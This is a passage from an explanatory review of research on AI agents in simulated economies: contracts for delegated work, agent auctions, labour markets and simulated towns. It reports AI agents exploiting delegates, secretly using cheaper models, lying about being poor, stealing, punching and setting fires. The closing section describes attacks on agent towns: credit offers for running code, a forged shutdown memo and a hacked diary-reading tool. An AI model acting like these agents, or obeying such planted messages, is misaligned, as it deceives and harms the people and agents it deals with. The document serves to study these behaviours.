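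In runs with a centralised start, centres exploited delegates in 52.9% of the rounds that delegates served after the first epoch, compared with 42.2% in runs with a decentralised start. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that centres took 104.4% of the gains from sharing fees after a centralised start, so delegates as a whole would have been better off alone. After a decentralised start, centres took 91.9%. An honest centre would also do well, because it bears no loss of control. Its share would be 2.5/m, where m is the size of the group, or 83% in a group of three and 36% in a group of seven. Both measured shares are higher than these.

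The researchers then showed the larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that Luna's agents had faced and recorded what it would have done. Sol's answers did not affect the simulations, so the researchers never simulated a society of Sol agents.

| Decision | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered to lead | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Began to exploit someone, all groups | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| Began to exploit someone, groups of 3 to 7 | 20.8% | 31.5% |
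| Began to exploit someone, larger groups | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| Share of available delegates chosen when exploiting | 81.6% | 74.3% |

Models were almost always willing to lead, so their willingness doesn't predict how they will treat their followers. Luna's overall rate of exploitation is higher than its rate in either of the two size ranges because it also includes groups of two, where the rate was higher. A delegate in a group of two pays 1.1 per round even when the centre is honest, so the centre could expect to lose the delegate anyway.

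In 440 situations only Sol chose to exploit. An automatic analysis of the models' written explanations found that Luna's focused on the higher fees that would follow a departure, and Sol's on replacing the delegates who left. Whatever caused the choices, Sol's reasoning fits the simulation better than the theory does. The theory assumes that nobody fills a vacancy, but in the simulation other agents could join at the next transition, and a hidden rule gave former members a one-in-two chance each time of being allowed back.

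In a group of seven, the vacancy would have to last about 200 rounds before exploiting one delegate became unprofitable, and each simulation lasted only 100. Even in a group of three, it would have to last about 14 rounds. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own payoff and referred to exploitation neutrally as "alternative treatment", so Sol may simply have been playing the game better. If a company lets an agent manage others and replacements are easy to find, the managed agents' right to leave gives the company little assurance that they won't be exploited.

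By the four features, these groups are only partly companies. Members share a cost, but they own nothing jointly and do no work. The researchers set the rule for splitting the fee and the powers of a centre, while the agents chose who led and who followed. The cycle of growth and collapse looks like Axtell's, but his firms fail because members stop working, whereas these groups fail because leaders take too much. The rule that removes exploited delegates also guarantees much of the turnover.

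### Models, time or tools

There is very little evidence that AI agents form companies spontaneously. The agents did not create all four features in any of these demonstrations, and where they had the most freedom to choose partners, the designers had already fixed the terms of partnership. A limitation of the models could explain this, but several other explanations are at least as plausible.

The simplest explanation is that most simulated agents have no reason to form a company. Axtell shows that without increasing returns and under equal sharing, a worker is never strictly better off joining a firm. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, one agent could solve a puzzle alone and keep the whole reward, so even skilled entrepreneurs might not have founded a company there.

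The models may also be poor at founding organisations. *Homo Agenticus* describes agents as absorbed in their assigned roles and much more alike than people are, which reduces the gain from dividing labour. Krishnan and Imas saw a similar lack of initiative in their agents, which never turned IOUs into money. But Luna volunteered to lead almost every time it had the chance, so agents may no longer lack initiative once the software offers them a clear option.

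Short runs are a less convincing explanation for why the agents didn't form companies. Over a simulated year, Arena's agents arranged cartels and wholesale deals, but Andon Labs doesn't report that they formed any companies. A longer run wouldn't have changed their incentive to maximise their own balances.

Missing tools probably matter more. An agent that works today for a share of next month's income needs assurance that its partner will pay, and in Zhang and Shang's worlds a winning candidate broke its promise of work without penalty. Krishnan lists ownership, shared records, ledgers and approvals among the things a firm of agents needs, and he points out that a prompt cannot bind agents that arrive later. Rules mattered about as much as models in the simple markets that Chupilkin tested, and they probably matter at least as much in a company, which is more complicated.

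An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could set tasks that reward joint work, give agents in half the worlds a command for signing contracts that the ledger enforces, and vary the model and the length of the run independently. If companies formed only in the worlds with contracts, missing tools would mostly explain their earlier absence, rather than the models' supposed lack of initiative. Even with contracts, agents might prefer not to found companies with one another, because an agent that needs more workers can start its own sub-agents and keep all the income.

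## Hiring sub-agents: contracts, auctions and chains of delegation

An agent can delegate work to a sub-agent it starts itself or to somebody else's agent, which charges for the work. The two arrangements can look identical in software, and much like a call to an ordinary tool, because in each case the agent sends a request and gets back a result. They differ in who pays for the work and who gains from doing it cheaply.

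A tool runs fixed code, like the ordering command in *AutoVend*. A copy is another instance of a model, with its own instructions but no money, like the sub-agent that stocks the machine in *Vending-Bench*. A copy can misread an instruction or forget a task, but it doesn't profit from careless work, because the agent that started it pays for every token. A hired agent has its own budget and goal, usually because it has a different owner, and it keeps any money it doesn't spend on the job.

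### Paying for work that nobody sees

Suppose a company sends a long lease to an outside AI agent and gets back a list of problems. The company can't tell whether a leading model read every clause or a small one skimmed the first few pages. Economists call this moral hazard, which *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) defines as hidden actions that are not in the client's best interests.

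Charging by the token, as most model providers do, makes the problem worse. It rewards an agent for long answers and for overthinking easy questions, and the agent can still run a cheaper model in secret. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a linear contract instead, which pays the agent a fixed share α of the value of its output. The agent pays for its own tokens and chooses both the model and the number of tokens, x. The principal sees only the quality of the answers, q, measured as the percentage that are correct:

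q = M·(1 − e^(−k(x − b)))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, b is the number of tokens it uses before it gets anything right, and k is how quickly accuracy rises after that. Each additional token helps less than the one before. If a token costs c, the agent earns αq − cx. As its share α rises, the agent spends more tokens on the cheap model, until at a certain share it earns more by switching to the better one.

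To fit these curves, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small open models on 2,962 competition problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. On MATH, the smaller of two Llama models can reach 50% accuracy and the larger 82%, at four times the price per token. The agent should switch to the larger model when its share reaches 36.7%, and the fitted values imply that accuracy then jumps from about 47% to 70%. Paying this share is worthwhile for the principal, who keeps 63.3% of the 70%, or about 45 points, compared with about 37 under the best contract for the smaller model.

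A learning program then played the hired agent for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions. It received a random share each time and had to find by trial and error which model and token budget paid best. The table compares the share at which it switched with the share the theory predicts.

| Cheaper and dearer model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
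| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 36.7% | 40.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | 73.1% | 81.7% | 30.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 25.5% | 28.6% | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B | never | never | never | never |

The last pair shows why a better model may stay unused at any share. DeepSeek's accuracy on MATH reaches at most 75%, compared with 50% for Llama, but DeepSeek uses almost 1,000 tokens before it gets anything right, and its price is one and a half times Llama's.

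These percentages are weak evidence of what real agents would demand, because in most cases Sreenivas and Larson set the more expensive model's price so that a switch would occur. They also used a single random seed. More usefully, a simple learner with no knowledge of the theory came within about 16% of every predicted threshold. Language models in the same role did worse. Three larger models, which saw the results of their last 20 decisions, chose the better model more often as the share rose, but all bought too few tokens, and two switched too readily at low shares.

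### Adding an intermediary

A simpler example shows what happens when the hired agent passes the job on. A task is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A cheap model costs 2 to run and succeeds half the time, while a strong model costs 14 and succeeds 90% of the time. The principal sees only whether the task succeeded.

If the hired agent receives a share α, it earns 50α − 2 on average with the cheap model and 90α − 14 with the strong one. The strong model pays at least as well when:

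90α − 14 ≥ 50α − 2, which means α ≥ 30%

At a 30% share, the principal keeps 70% of 90, or 63. With the cheap model, a 4% share is enough to cover the cost of 2, and the principal keeps 48. The principal therefore pays for the strong model.

Now put an intermediary between them that does no work, has no costs, and can't see which model the worker uses. The principal gives the intermediary a share β of the value, and the intermediary decides how much of that to pass on. It has to give the worker 30% of the value to get the strong model but only 4% to get the cheap one, so it chooses the strong model when:

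90(β − 0.30) ≥ 50(β − 0.04), which means β ≥ 62.5%

The principal would then keep 37.5% of 90, or 33.75. It would keep 48 with the cheap model, because a 4% share passed straight through to the worker covers the worker's cost. The principal therefore chooses the cheap model, and the chance of success falls from 90% to 50%, although nobody has lied or broken an agreement. With two intermediaries, the first would need 136% of the value before it preferred the strong model, so no share would be large enough.

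Real intermediaries often earn their margin by finding good workers or checking their output. The example leaves out these services to isolate the cost of adding a party that has to be paid to care about quality. That cost disappears if the intermediary runs the model itself as a copy, because it then pays the 2 or 14 directly and, like the hired agent, prefers the strong model once its share reaches 30%. A long chain of an agent's own sub-agents therefore poses a different economic problem from a long chain of contractors, even when both exchange the same messages.

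Sreenivas and Larson also consider a contract in which the agent pays an upfront fee and keeps the full value of the result. In their model, this removes the problem of hidden effort because the agent receives all the gains from extra work. In the example, the agent could pay up to 76 for the job and still break even on average. At that fee, however, it would lose 90 one time in ten (the fee plus the 14 it spent on the model), and an agent with a small balance could not survive many such losses. The fee is also impossible where the law or the platform forbids charging an agent for work.

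### Economy of Minds

A market can hire an agent for each step of a job, rather than using one contract for the whole job. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market at Harvard and MIT from agents that share one language model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a prompt that determines when it is eligible to act, another that determines what it does, a balance of virtual money and a bid.

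At every step, the eligible agent with the highest bid wins the right to act and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent collects the reward. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 6, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5, a profit of 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 6, and the verifier pays 6 and receives 10.

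If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 6 and the other two keep their profits, even if the planner made the mistake. Losses spread to them only over many tasks. The software deletes agents that run out of money, and a new verifier with no rivals starts with a bid close to zero. The executor then pays 5 and receives almost nothing, so it begins to lose money too. Agents also pay rent, which gradually removes those that never win. New agents are variations on the richest survivor or corrected versions of failed ones.

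In Qi and colleagues' paper, the software sets each agent's bid once, slightly above its competitors' so that the agent wins its first auction, and never changes the bid. The Kempner Institute, by contrast, describes the agents as estimating how well suited they are to a task and bidding accordingly. Qi and colleagues tried letting the model choose bids, but the fixed rule worked best. During testing, they freeze the population and no money moves.

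They restricted each agent so that it could not do the whole job well alone. On MATH, the agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time, and on the finance questions each had only one of four tools. The comparison systems had no such limits except where noted in the table. Higher scores are better in the first three rows, and lower scores are better in the last two.

| Task | Mean | Best run | Comparison |
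|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B (% correct) | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9, one agent |
| Finance questions (% correct) | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0, one agent |
| Science questions (% correct) | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 mean and 5.0 best, self-improving agents |
| Chip design (energy × delay) | 39.3 | – | 43.1, one agent; 80.2, specialised program |
| Cloud data transfer (cost) | 673 | 657 | 930, evolving coding agent; 999, repeated attempts by agents without a market |

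Qi and colleagues highlight an improvement on MATH from 15.9% to 57.0%, the result of their best run. That run beats the single agent, whose score they took from published results, but the mean is eight points below that score. The finance and science tests have only 20 questions each, so one question is worth five points, and the best science run got four right, while the comparison got one. The gains in chip design and data transfer are more convincing, although the team has not yet compared the market with a single model given the same amount of computing.

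Tests that removed parts of the system suggest that the auction contributes less than the turnover of agents. Mean accuracy on the finance questions fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, a loss of about one question. It fell to 33.5% when successful agents could not reproduce and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed agents. The market may therefore serve mainly to select good prompts.

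That selection also affected who checked the work. In the science test, the prompt of one line of executors grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as substituting an answer back into the original equations. Early chains passed work through separate verifiers and literature agents, whereas later ones were shorter and relied on executors that checked their own work. This may be efficient, but an agent is less likely to catch its own mistakes than another agent is. Even separate verifiers are only partly independent, because all these agents run on the same model.

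### Agents that learn what to bid

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that the agents in Economy of Minds "are not economic actors", because they don't adjust their participation to earn more. In their own system, mostly developed at Google DeepMind, each agent buys a half-finished task, improves it and sells it to the next. A small neural network estimates what the task is worth to the agent, which is the expected resale price minus the cost of running the model. It then learns how far below that value to bid, since a lower bid makes more profit if it wins but wins less often.

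The arrangement depends on competition at every step. Gemp and colleagues tested this with simulated translators, where translating French to English cost 50 cents directly and 2 cents through Spanish. With a single agent on each route, some steps had only one buyer, which learned to bid almost nothing. The agent selling to it could not recover its costs and went bankrupt. That left other steps with a single buyer, and eventually the whole market failed. With two agents on each route, two of the four bidding methods kept the market going, and with four agents all of them did.

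Too much competition can also keep agents away. If every agent has an exact copy, the copies bid away all the profit and have no reason to take part, so an owner would not put a copy of its own agent into the market. Gemp and colleagues therefore aim for a market of similar but not identical agents. The chain with an intermediary lacked this competitive pressure on margins, but the auction also works partly because each agent risks its own money by paying before it knows how much it will receive.

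In a simulated research service where publishers' agents competed to supply documents, the market answered 73.4% of questions correctly over the last 100 tasks. A single agent using the same small Gemini model answered 48.4% correctly, and one using a much larger model answered 78.8% at ten times the market's cost. The market's accuracy depended heavily on the bidding method, and was only 40% with another method. The system isn't fully decentralised, because a central model, which accounts for almost half the cost, scores each agent's relevance before bidding starts.

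### Labour markets for AI agents

An agent that bids for work needs some idea of whether it can do the job. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 software repairs and the number of tokens they would use. The models succeeded on 75% to 81% of the repairs, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

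Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated the lowest price at which each model would expect to break even, given a penalty of 2 dollars for failure:

b = (token cost + 2·(1 − p)) / p

Here p is the model's own estimate of its chance of success. Each model won a job if its price was below a random limit of up to $1. Without token costs, Gemini's average confidence of 92.9% gives a price of $0.15, while GPT-5.2's 63.2% gives $1.16, above the highest limit. Gemini won 84.6% of auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks. Showing the models their past results made their predictions more accurate but closed little of the profit gap between their bids and perfectly informed bids. Newer models may estimate their chances of success better, but a buyer would be unwise to assume so.

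Clients can judge an agent by its record instead of its assessment of itself, but a reputation takes time to build. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* argues that clients will hesitate to hire new agents whose quality they can't judge, which gives those agents fewer chances to prove themselves. Economists use the term "adverse selection" for this kind of uncertainty about quality.

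*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates such a market, called AI-Work. In each of 100 rounds, the platform lists 16 jobs, and agents either bid for some or spend the round training. The platform scores a bid by multiplying reputation to the power of 0.6 by price to the power of −0.4, then adds some randomness. Without the randomness, an agent whose reputation is 37% lower than a rival's can match the rival's score by bidding half the price.

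Chiu and colleagues ran the market ten times with eight language models and two simple fixed strategies. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15.0%. Its prices averaged 55% of the clients' budgets, and it trained in only 2.9% of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and had the highest reputation, but won 10.9% of the market. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and did worse than both fixed strategies. So the market mostly rewarded low prices, which may partly reflect the weight the designers gave to price.

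The platform's rules also affected how much agents trained. Agents undercut one another and trained less when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices. They trained more, and clients benefited, when they were paid for the quality of their work instead of a flat fee. In the main experiments, however, the software draws the quality of each job from the agent's skill score, so a worker can't secretly use a cheaper model. AI-Work tests whether pay encourages training, while Sreenivas and Larson's contracts address effort on the job, and a platform that hires real agents would face both problems.

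AI agents can also take several jobs at once, so one agent with a good reputation could serve much of the market. In separate runs with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score. These agents did not use language models, so the result describes the platform's rules and not how AI agents would behave.

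### Supervising a chain

*Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a marketplace that broadcasts a client's request to competing hubs, each representing a group of agents, and picks the winner by auction. The client would then deal with a hub instead of the agent that does the work, which is convenient but makes supervision harder.

Instructions can lose detail at each handover. Suppose a request contains ten conditions and each handover preserves each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. After three handovers, the chance that all ten remain is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Krishnan's simulated company lost a crucial decision in this way. Its agents could have shared the original documents, but an intermediary may not want to show its workers what the client is paying.

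Agents tend to pass on more access than their sub-agents need, because that is easier than working out the minimum. If a client authorises an agent to spend 500 dollars and the agent gives the same authorisation to three sub-agents, the sub-agents could spend 1,500 dollars between them unless the payment system counts all purchases against one limit. The software that issues permissions could require each one to be narrower than the permission it came from, and cancel them all when the client withdraws the original.

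Delegation also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad result. The client dealt only with the intermediary, which may have passed on the request correctly. The worker may have used a weak model without breaking its contract. In Economy of Minds, the agent that acted last pays for a failure, so even a perfect ledger of payments would not show who caused it. Courts may eventually assign liability by rule, but whoever must fix the fault needs to know which agent made which decision, on what instructions and with which model.

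A reliable record of which model the worker ran would also let the principal in a chain keep more. If the intermediary in the earlier example could verify the worker's model and pay for that model directly, the principal would again need to give up only 30%, and would keep 63 instead of 48.

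## Simulated towns: the effect of model, memory and length of run

In a simulated town, researchers can replace the model behind every inhabitant, or remove the inhabitants' memories, and measure the effect on the whole economy. Two projects from 2026 did this. In the first, three researchers ran a simulated town set in Nepal 98 times and compared matched runs. The second, from a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, includes commands for theft and arson. Its published results come from one run per town.

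### More tourists, the same wages

Regmi and colleagues modelled their town on the Lakeside district of Pokhara and gave it 762 businesses in their real locations. The 100 agents work shifts, buy food and move around, and each perceives only what is within 80 metres. Some own a business and can set its prices and pay its wages. A standard run lasts two simulated weeks.

Tourists, who are not among the 100 agents, bring in money from outside, and the researchers decide how many arrive. The table compares eight runs with few tourists and nine with many. Amounts are in rupees.

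| | 0.5 tourists per hour | 6 tourists per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid to agents | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Total revenue rose by a factor of 4.62, because 1.50 times as many businesses traded and their average revenue was 3.07 times as high (the factors are rounded). Tourists reached more businesses and spent more at each. Wages barely changed, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the prices of about a dozen of the 3,981 menu items.

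Regmi and colleagues conclude that extra demand reaches businesses but goes no further. In their accounts, tourist spending rose by about 1,046,000 rupees and revenue by about 1,048,000, so nearly all the extra revenue was the tourists' own money. The rest of the revenue, presumably from residents' purchases, stayed at about 202,000 rupees. The figure of 4.62 therefore mostly reflects how many tourists the researchers sent and is weak evidence about the agents.

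The flat wages and prices depend more on the agents, but also on the design. The software doesn't raise wages or prices when sales go up, so an owner has to decide to. Only some of the 100 agents own a business, and if each owner has one, most of the 762 businesses have no agent who could change their wages or prices. Agents used the price-setting command about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 commands. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agents neglecting this command from the effect of the fixed starting menus.

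Two weeks is also a short time for wages to rise. Many human restaurant owners would keep their prices the same through a busy fortnight, so the result is only surprising if it lasts. The researchers ran longer simulations, but did not vary the number of tourists in them. As a simple test, they suggest reminding owners in the prompt that they can raise wages when business is good. If wages then rose, it would mean the agents had overlooked the option, and a designer could fix this with one sentence in the prompt.

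### A windfall with little to buy

The cash grant tested the same question by giving 5,000 rupees directly to each of 20 agents. The software picked them at random in each run and paid them after the first day. They never spent most of the money. The other 80 agents lived in the same town and met the same tourists, so they serve as a control group within each run.

The chosen agents still held 96.7% of the grant 13 days later. Over that time they spent an average of 2,096 rupees, compared with 1,896 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

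The agents that Regmi and colleagues describe as savers may not have needed the money. A typical agent ended a normal run with about 24,000 rupees, enough for more than five months at the control group's rate of spending, and people with that much cash tend to spend less of a windfall than people who are short of it. The only purchasing command that the researchers name is for food, and an agent that has eaten has little reason to buy more. Studies of human windfalls also usually allow more time. A well-known study of the 2001 American tax rebates measured spending over three months.

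A better comparison would give the money to agents who were nearly broke, in a town with more to buy. Zhang and Shang's agents, who could run out of energy and drop out, did give small sums to others who needed money.

### Two weeks, three months, half a year

Most simulations of this kind stop after a week or two. To find out what these short runs miss, Regmi and colleagues ranked the agents by wealth at the start and end of a run and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the order has not changed, and 0 means the first ranking does not help predict the second. They also counted how many agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution. If wealth were reshuffled at random, 80% would move.

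| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents who changed fifth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

After two weeks the rich appear to stay rich, but after 12 weeks almost half the agents have moved up or down. All four of the 12-week runs had a lower correlation than all nine of the two-week runs. If run length made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 715, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure despite the small number of runs. The value for 26 weeks comes from a single run and could be quite inaccurate.

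Some decline in the correlation is to be expected, since small gains and losses add up. If the wealth ranking had kept changing at the rate of the first two weeks, the correlation would have been 0.80 (0.964⁶) after 12 weeks and 0.62 (0.964¹³) after 26. The measured values are higher, so the agents changed places more slowly later on. Inequality in the long simulation also stopped falling after about ten weeks, so the town doesn't seem to be heading towards equality.

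A researcher with only the two-week data could have predicted that the ranking would loosen, but not that the loosening would slow down. The tourist and cash experiments also lasted two weeks, so later changes may not show up in them either. If a town takes about ten weeks to settle, money may also take more than two weeks to pass from owners to workers.

### Replacing the model and removing the memory

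Regmi and colleagues then changed one component at a time. In 18 runs they replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In 12 runs they removed the commands for writing, searching and reflecting on memories. In another 12 they gave the town a different layout, which they expected to have no effect. They paired runs with the same random seed and compared nine pairs for the model change and six each for the memory and layout changes. An asterisk means that the difference was in the same direction in every pair.

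| Measure | Model replaced | Memory removed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | +5.8%* | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Rank correlation of wealth | −4.3%* | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| Median wealth | −22.9%* | −4.1% | −0.2% |
| Agents who changed fifth | +62.4%* | −9.0% | −7.5% |
| Variety of commands used | +5.6%* | −0.8% | −0.6% |
| Commands per run | +25.8%* | −5.3% | +9.0%* |
| Failed economic commands | +110.4%* | −4.4% | −15.5%* |
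| Failed invitations to talk | −2.8%* | −2.2%* | −0.3% |

The chance of nine pairs all agreeing by luck is the same as that of a coin landing on the same side nine times in a row, which is 2/2⁹, or 0.4%. For six pairs it is 2/2⁶, or 3.1%, the smallest value the test can give with six pairs, however large the effect. Replacing the model moved all eight measures in every pair, which chance can't plausibly explain.

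The cause is harder to determine, because the two models also differed in how well they worked with the software. Regmi and colleagues had to double the length limit on gpt-oss-20b's output, change how the server stored its intermediate results, and correct command names that the model garbled. Even then, its economic commands failed about twice as often as Qwen's. Some of the 22.9% fall in median wealth may therefore come from failed commands rather than from a difference in how the models handle money. A third model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, produced commands that the server rejected, and each of its six runs stopped within four simulated hours. The comparison therefore covers only two fairly small open models, and the leading commercial models might differ from each other by more or by less.

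The distinction between temperament and compatibility matters less to anyone who deploys agents, because switching to a cheaper model changes both at once. These results suggest that a company that switches should repeat its tests, even if the prompt and tools stay the same.

Removing memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality, though with six pairs the experiment could have missed a small effect, such as the 4.1% drop in median wealth. Removing memory was also a smaller change than it sounds. Agents with memory used the memory commands 1,369 times per run, only about once per agent per day. Without memory, the software still recorded what each agent owned, and an agent that is shown its money and its options can buy things without remembering the previous day.

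Park and colleagues found that their characters became less believable when they lost parts of their memory, but the researchers judged believability from interviews, in which a character has to recall its own life. Memory should also matter more in a business like the one in *Vending-Bench 2*, where the agent needs to remember which suppliers have cheated it. The Pokhara result applies to an economy of short, separate transactions.

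Regmi and colleagues treat the layout comparison as a placebo, yet two of its eight measures moved in the same direction in all six pairs. Either the layout matters slightly or the six pairs agreed by chance. This is a reason to be cautious about small effects, including the memory result marked with a single asterisk.

### A town where nobody could hang up

Inviting another agent to talk was the second most frequent command among agents in Pokhara, but it failed 97.2% of the time with Qwen and 94.8% with gpt-oss-20b. The most common error message was that the agent was already in too many conversations. The agents kept trying anyway, and this message appeared 3,894 times in one run.

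Regmi and colleagues stress that they chose the limit on conversations, but they find it notable that the agents never adapted. However, the study also reports that the command for leaving a conversation failed 97.7% of the time, and the command for accepting an invitation failed in all 1,413 attempts. An agent that can't leave a conversation can't make room for a new one, so it could have done little differently except give up.

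The failure also matters for the main economic result, because without conversation workers can't ask an employer for a raise and traders can't haggle. Nobody knows whether wages would have changed if conversations had worked, and this question seems at least as important as the prompt reminder that the researchers propose.

### Five towns with a police station

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents far more to do. Ten agents live in a town with over 40 locations, live news and New York's real weather, and they can use more than 120 commands. Each agent starts with three compute credits and has to spend credits to restore its energy. It earns more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also steal up to ten credits at a time, punch another agent or set fire to a building. Proposals become law if 70% of agents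 approve.

The researchers kept the roles, rules and starting conditions the same in five towns and changed only the model. Four towns ran on one model each and the fifth on a mixture of all four. The crime totals in the table count successful punches, thefts and arsons, and come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The last two columns come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Gini coefficient | Credits given away per agent per day |
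|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 0.59 | 4.44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The Gemini town had the most crimes, but only because it lasted longer than the Grok town, where all ten agents were dead after about four days. Both towns had about 46 crimes a day. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but still died within a week, because they did too little to replenish their energy. The Claude agents all survived and passed laws almost unanimously, with 98% of 332 votes in favour.

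Inequality is harder to compare because Akkil and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient only for surviving agents. By the usual formula, it can't exceed 0.9 for ten agents or 0.67 for three. The mixed town had three survivors, so its coefficient of 0.59 means that one of them held almost everything, a much more extreme outcome than the small difference from the other towns' coefficients suggests.

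Sources differ on the number of crimes. Fortune (2026) repeats the company's figure of 183 for Grok, while the raw output of an automatic classifier, which Akkil and colleagues also publish, gives 414 because it includes failed attempts and agents' remarks about crimes. Other differences are unexplained. The company reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The same paper lists 28 arsons for an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. The broad ranking of the towns is the same despite these discrepancies, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

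### Who suggested the punching?

Every agent in these towns has a need for influence, and its level falls over time. The prompt lists ways to restore it, such as writing a good blog post, getting a proposal accepted, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". Punching is one of the examples, but the next sentence says physical violence is criminal. The agent with the role of conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict". Another agent is supposed to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals.

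With such a prompt, an agent that punches another may be trying to follow its instructions. All five towns had the same prompt, so it can't explain why Gemini's agents fought and Claude's didn't. But it probably explains some of the violence, and a different prompt might have reduced the difference between the models. The models also weren't compared on equal terms. Grok ran in a mode without step-by-step reasoning, and Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions from each company to save money.

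The software enforces some rules and relies on the agents to follow others. Agents can vote only at the town hall, because the command doesn't work elsewhere. The ban on arson is only a sentence in the description of the arson command, and the Gemini agents burned buildings 111 times, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards inside the model will keep such systems predictable, and that they need a separate layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that software cannot take certain actions.

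Enforced limits are a sensible precaution, and Akkil and colleagues make a good case for checking each command before it runs. But the experiment doesn't show that safeguards in the model are useless, since no agent in the Claude town used the arson command, which was available there too. Emergence AI builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how companies make agents safe.

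### Does bad company corrupt?

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of only Claude agents but turned to threats and theft in a town they shared with other models. The company takes this as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe habits from the agents around it.

The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade, which ran on Claude. Kade threatened Flora, which ran on Gemini, once and stole from it twice, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home. Kade committed these three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed town's rate, we would expect only 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, with about a one-in-four chance of none. Provocation is still the natural explanation for this episode, but retaliation against an arsonist is different from a general decline in standards.

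Grok agents showed a much larger change in the opposite direction. Violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed town. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, since fights in the Grok town quickly became chains of retaliation. Roles may also have mattered, because Grok had three of the ten roles in the mixed town, while the mediator and the agent meant to destabilise rivals both ran on Gemini. But roles can't be the whole explanation, since the mediator committed only three violations. Swapping the roles between models would show how much neighbours and roles each contributed to the change.

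Crime counts also cover only one kind of misconduct. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the ledger and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent claimed to be poor while holding unspent credits, more than in any other town. The count is inflated because one lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and because a town with ten survivors has more time for lying. The Grok town had four confirmed cases in four days, nearly the same daily rate as the Claude town.

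The timing of the flags matters more. All 29 of the classifier's flags in the Claude town came after the first nine days, so a one-week run would have recorded a town without crimes or suspected lies. Akkil and colleagues found that the differences between towns were visible within a week. That holds for violence and survival, but the flagged misconduct took longer to appear, as did the changes in wealth in Pokhara.

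### Eight towns and three attacks

Emergence AI started a second edition with newer models on 29 June 2026, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). Seven towns each ran on a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 or Qwen 3.7 Max), and an eighth mixed several models. Inc. Russia reports that most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed town for 21.

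This time the researchers also attacked the towns. From the fourth day, they sent agents messages offering free credits to anyone who ran a piece of code. On the tenth day, they sent a forged town hall memo claiming that human lawmakers were about to shut the town down. On the thirteenth, they added a search tool, openly labelled as the product of a hack, that let agents read each other's private diaries.

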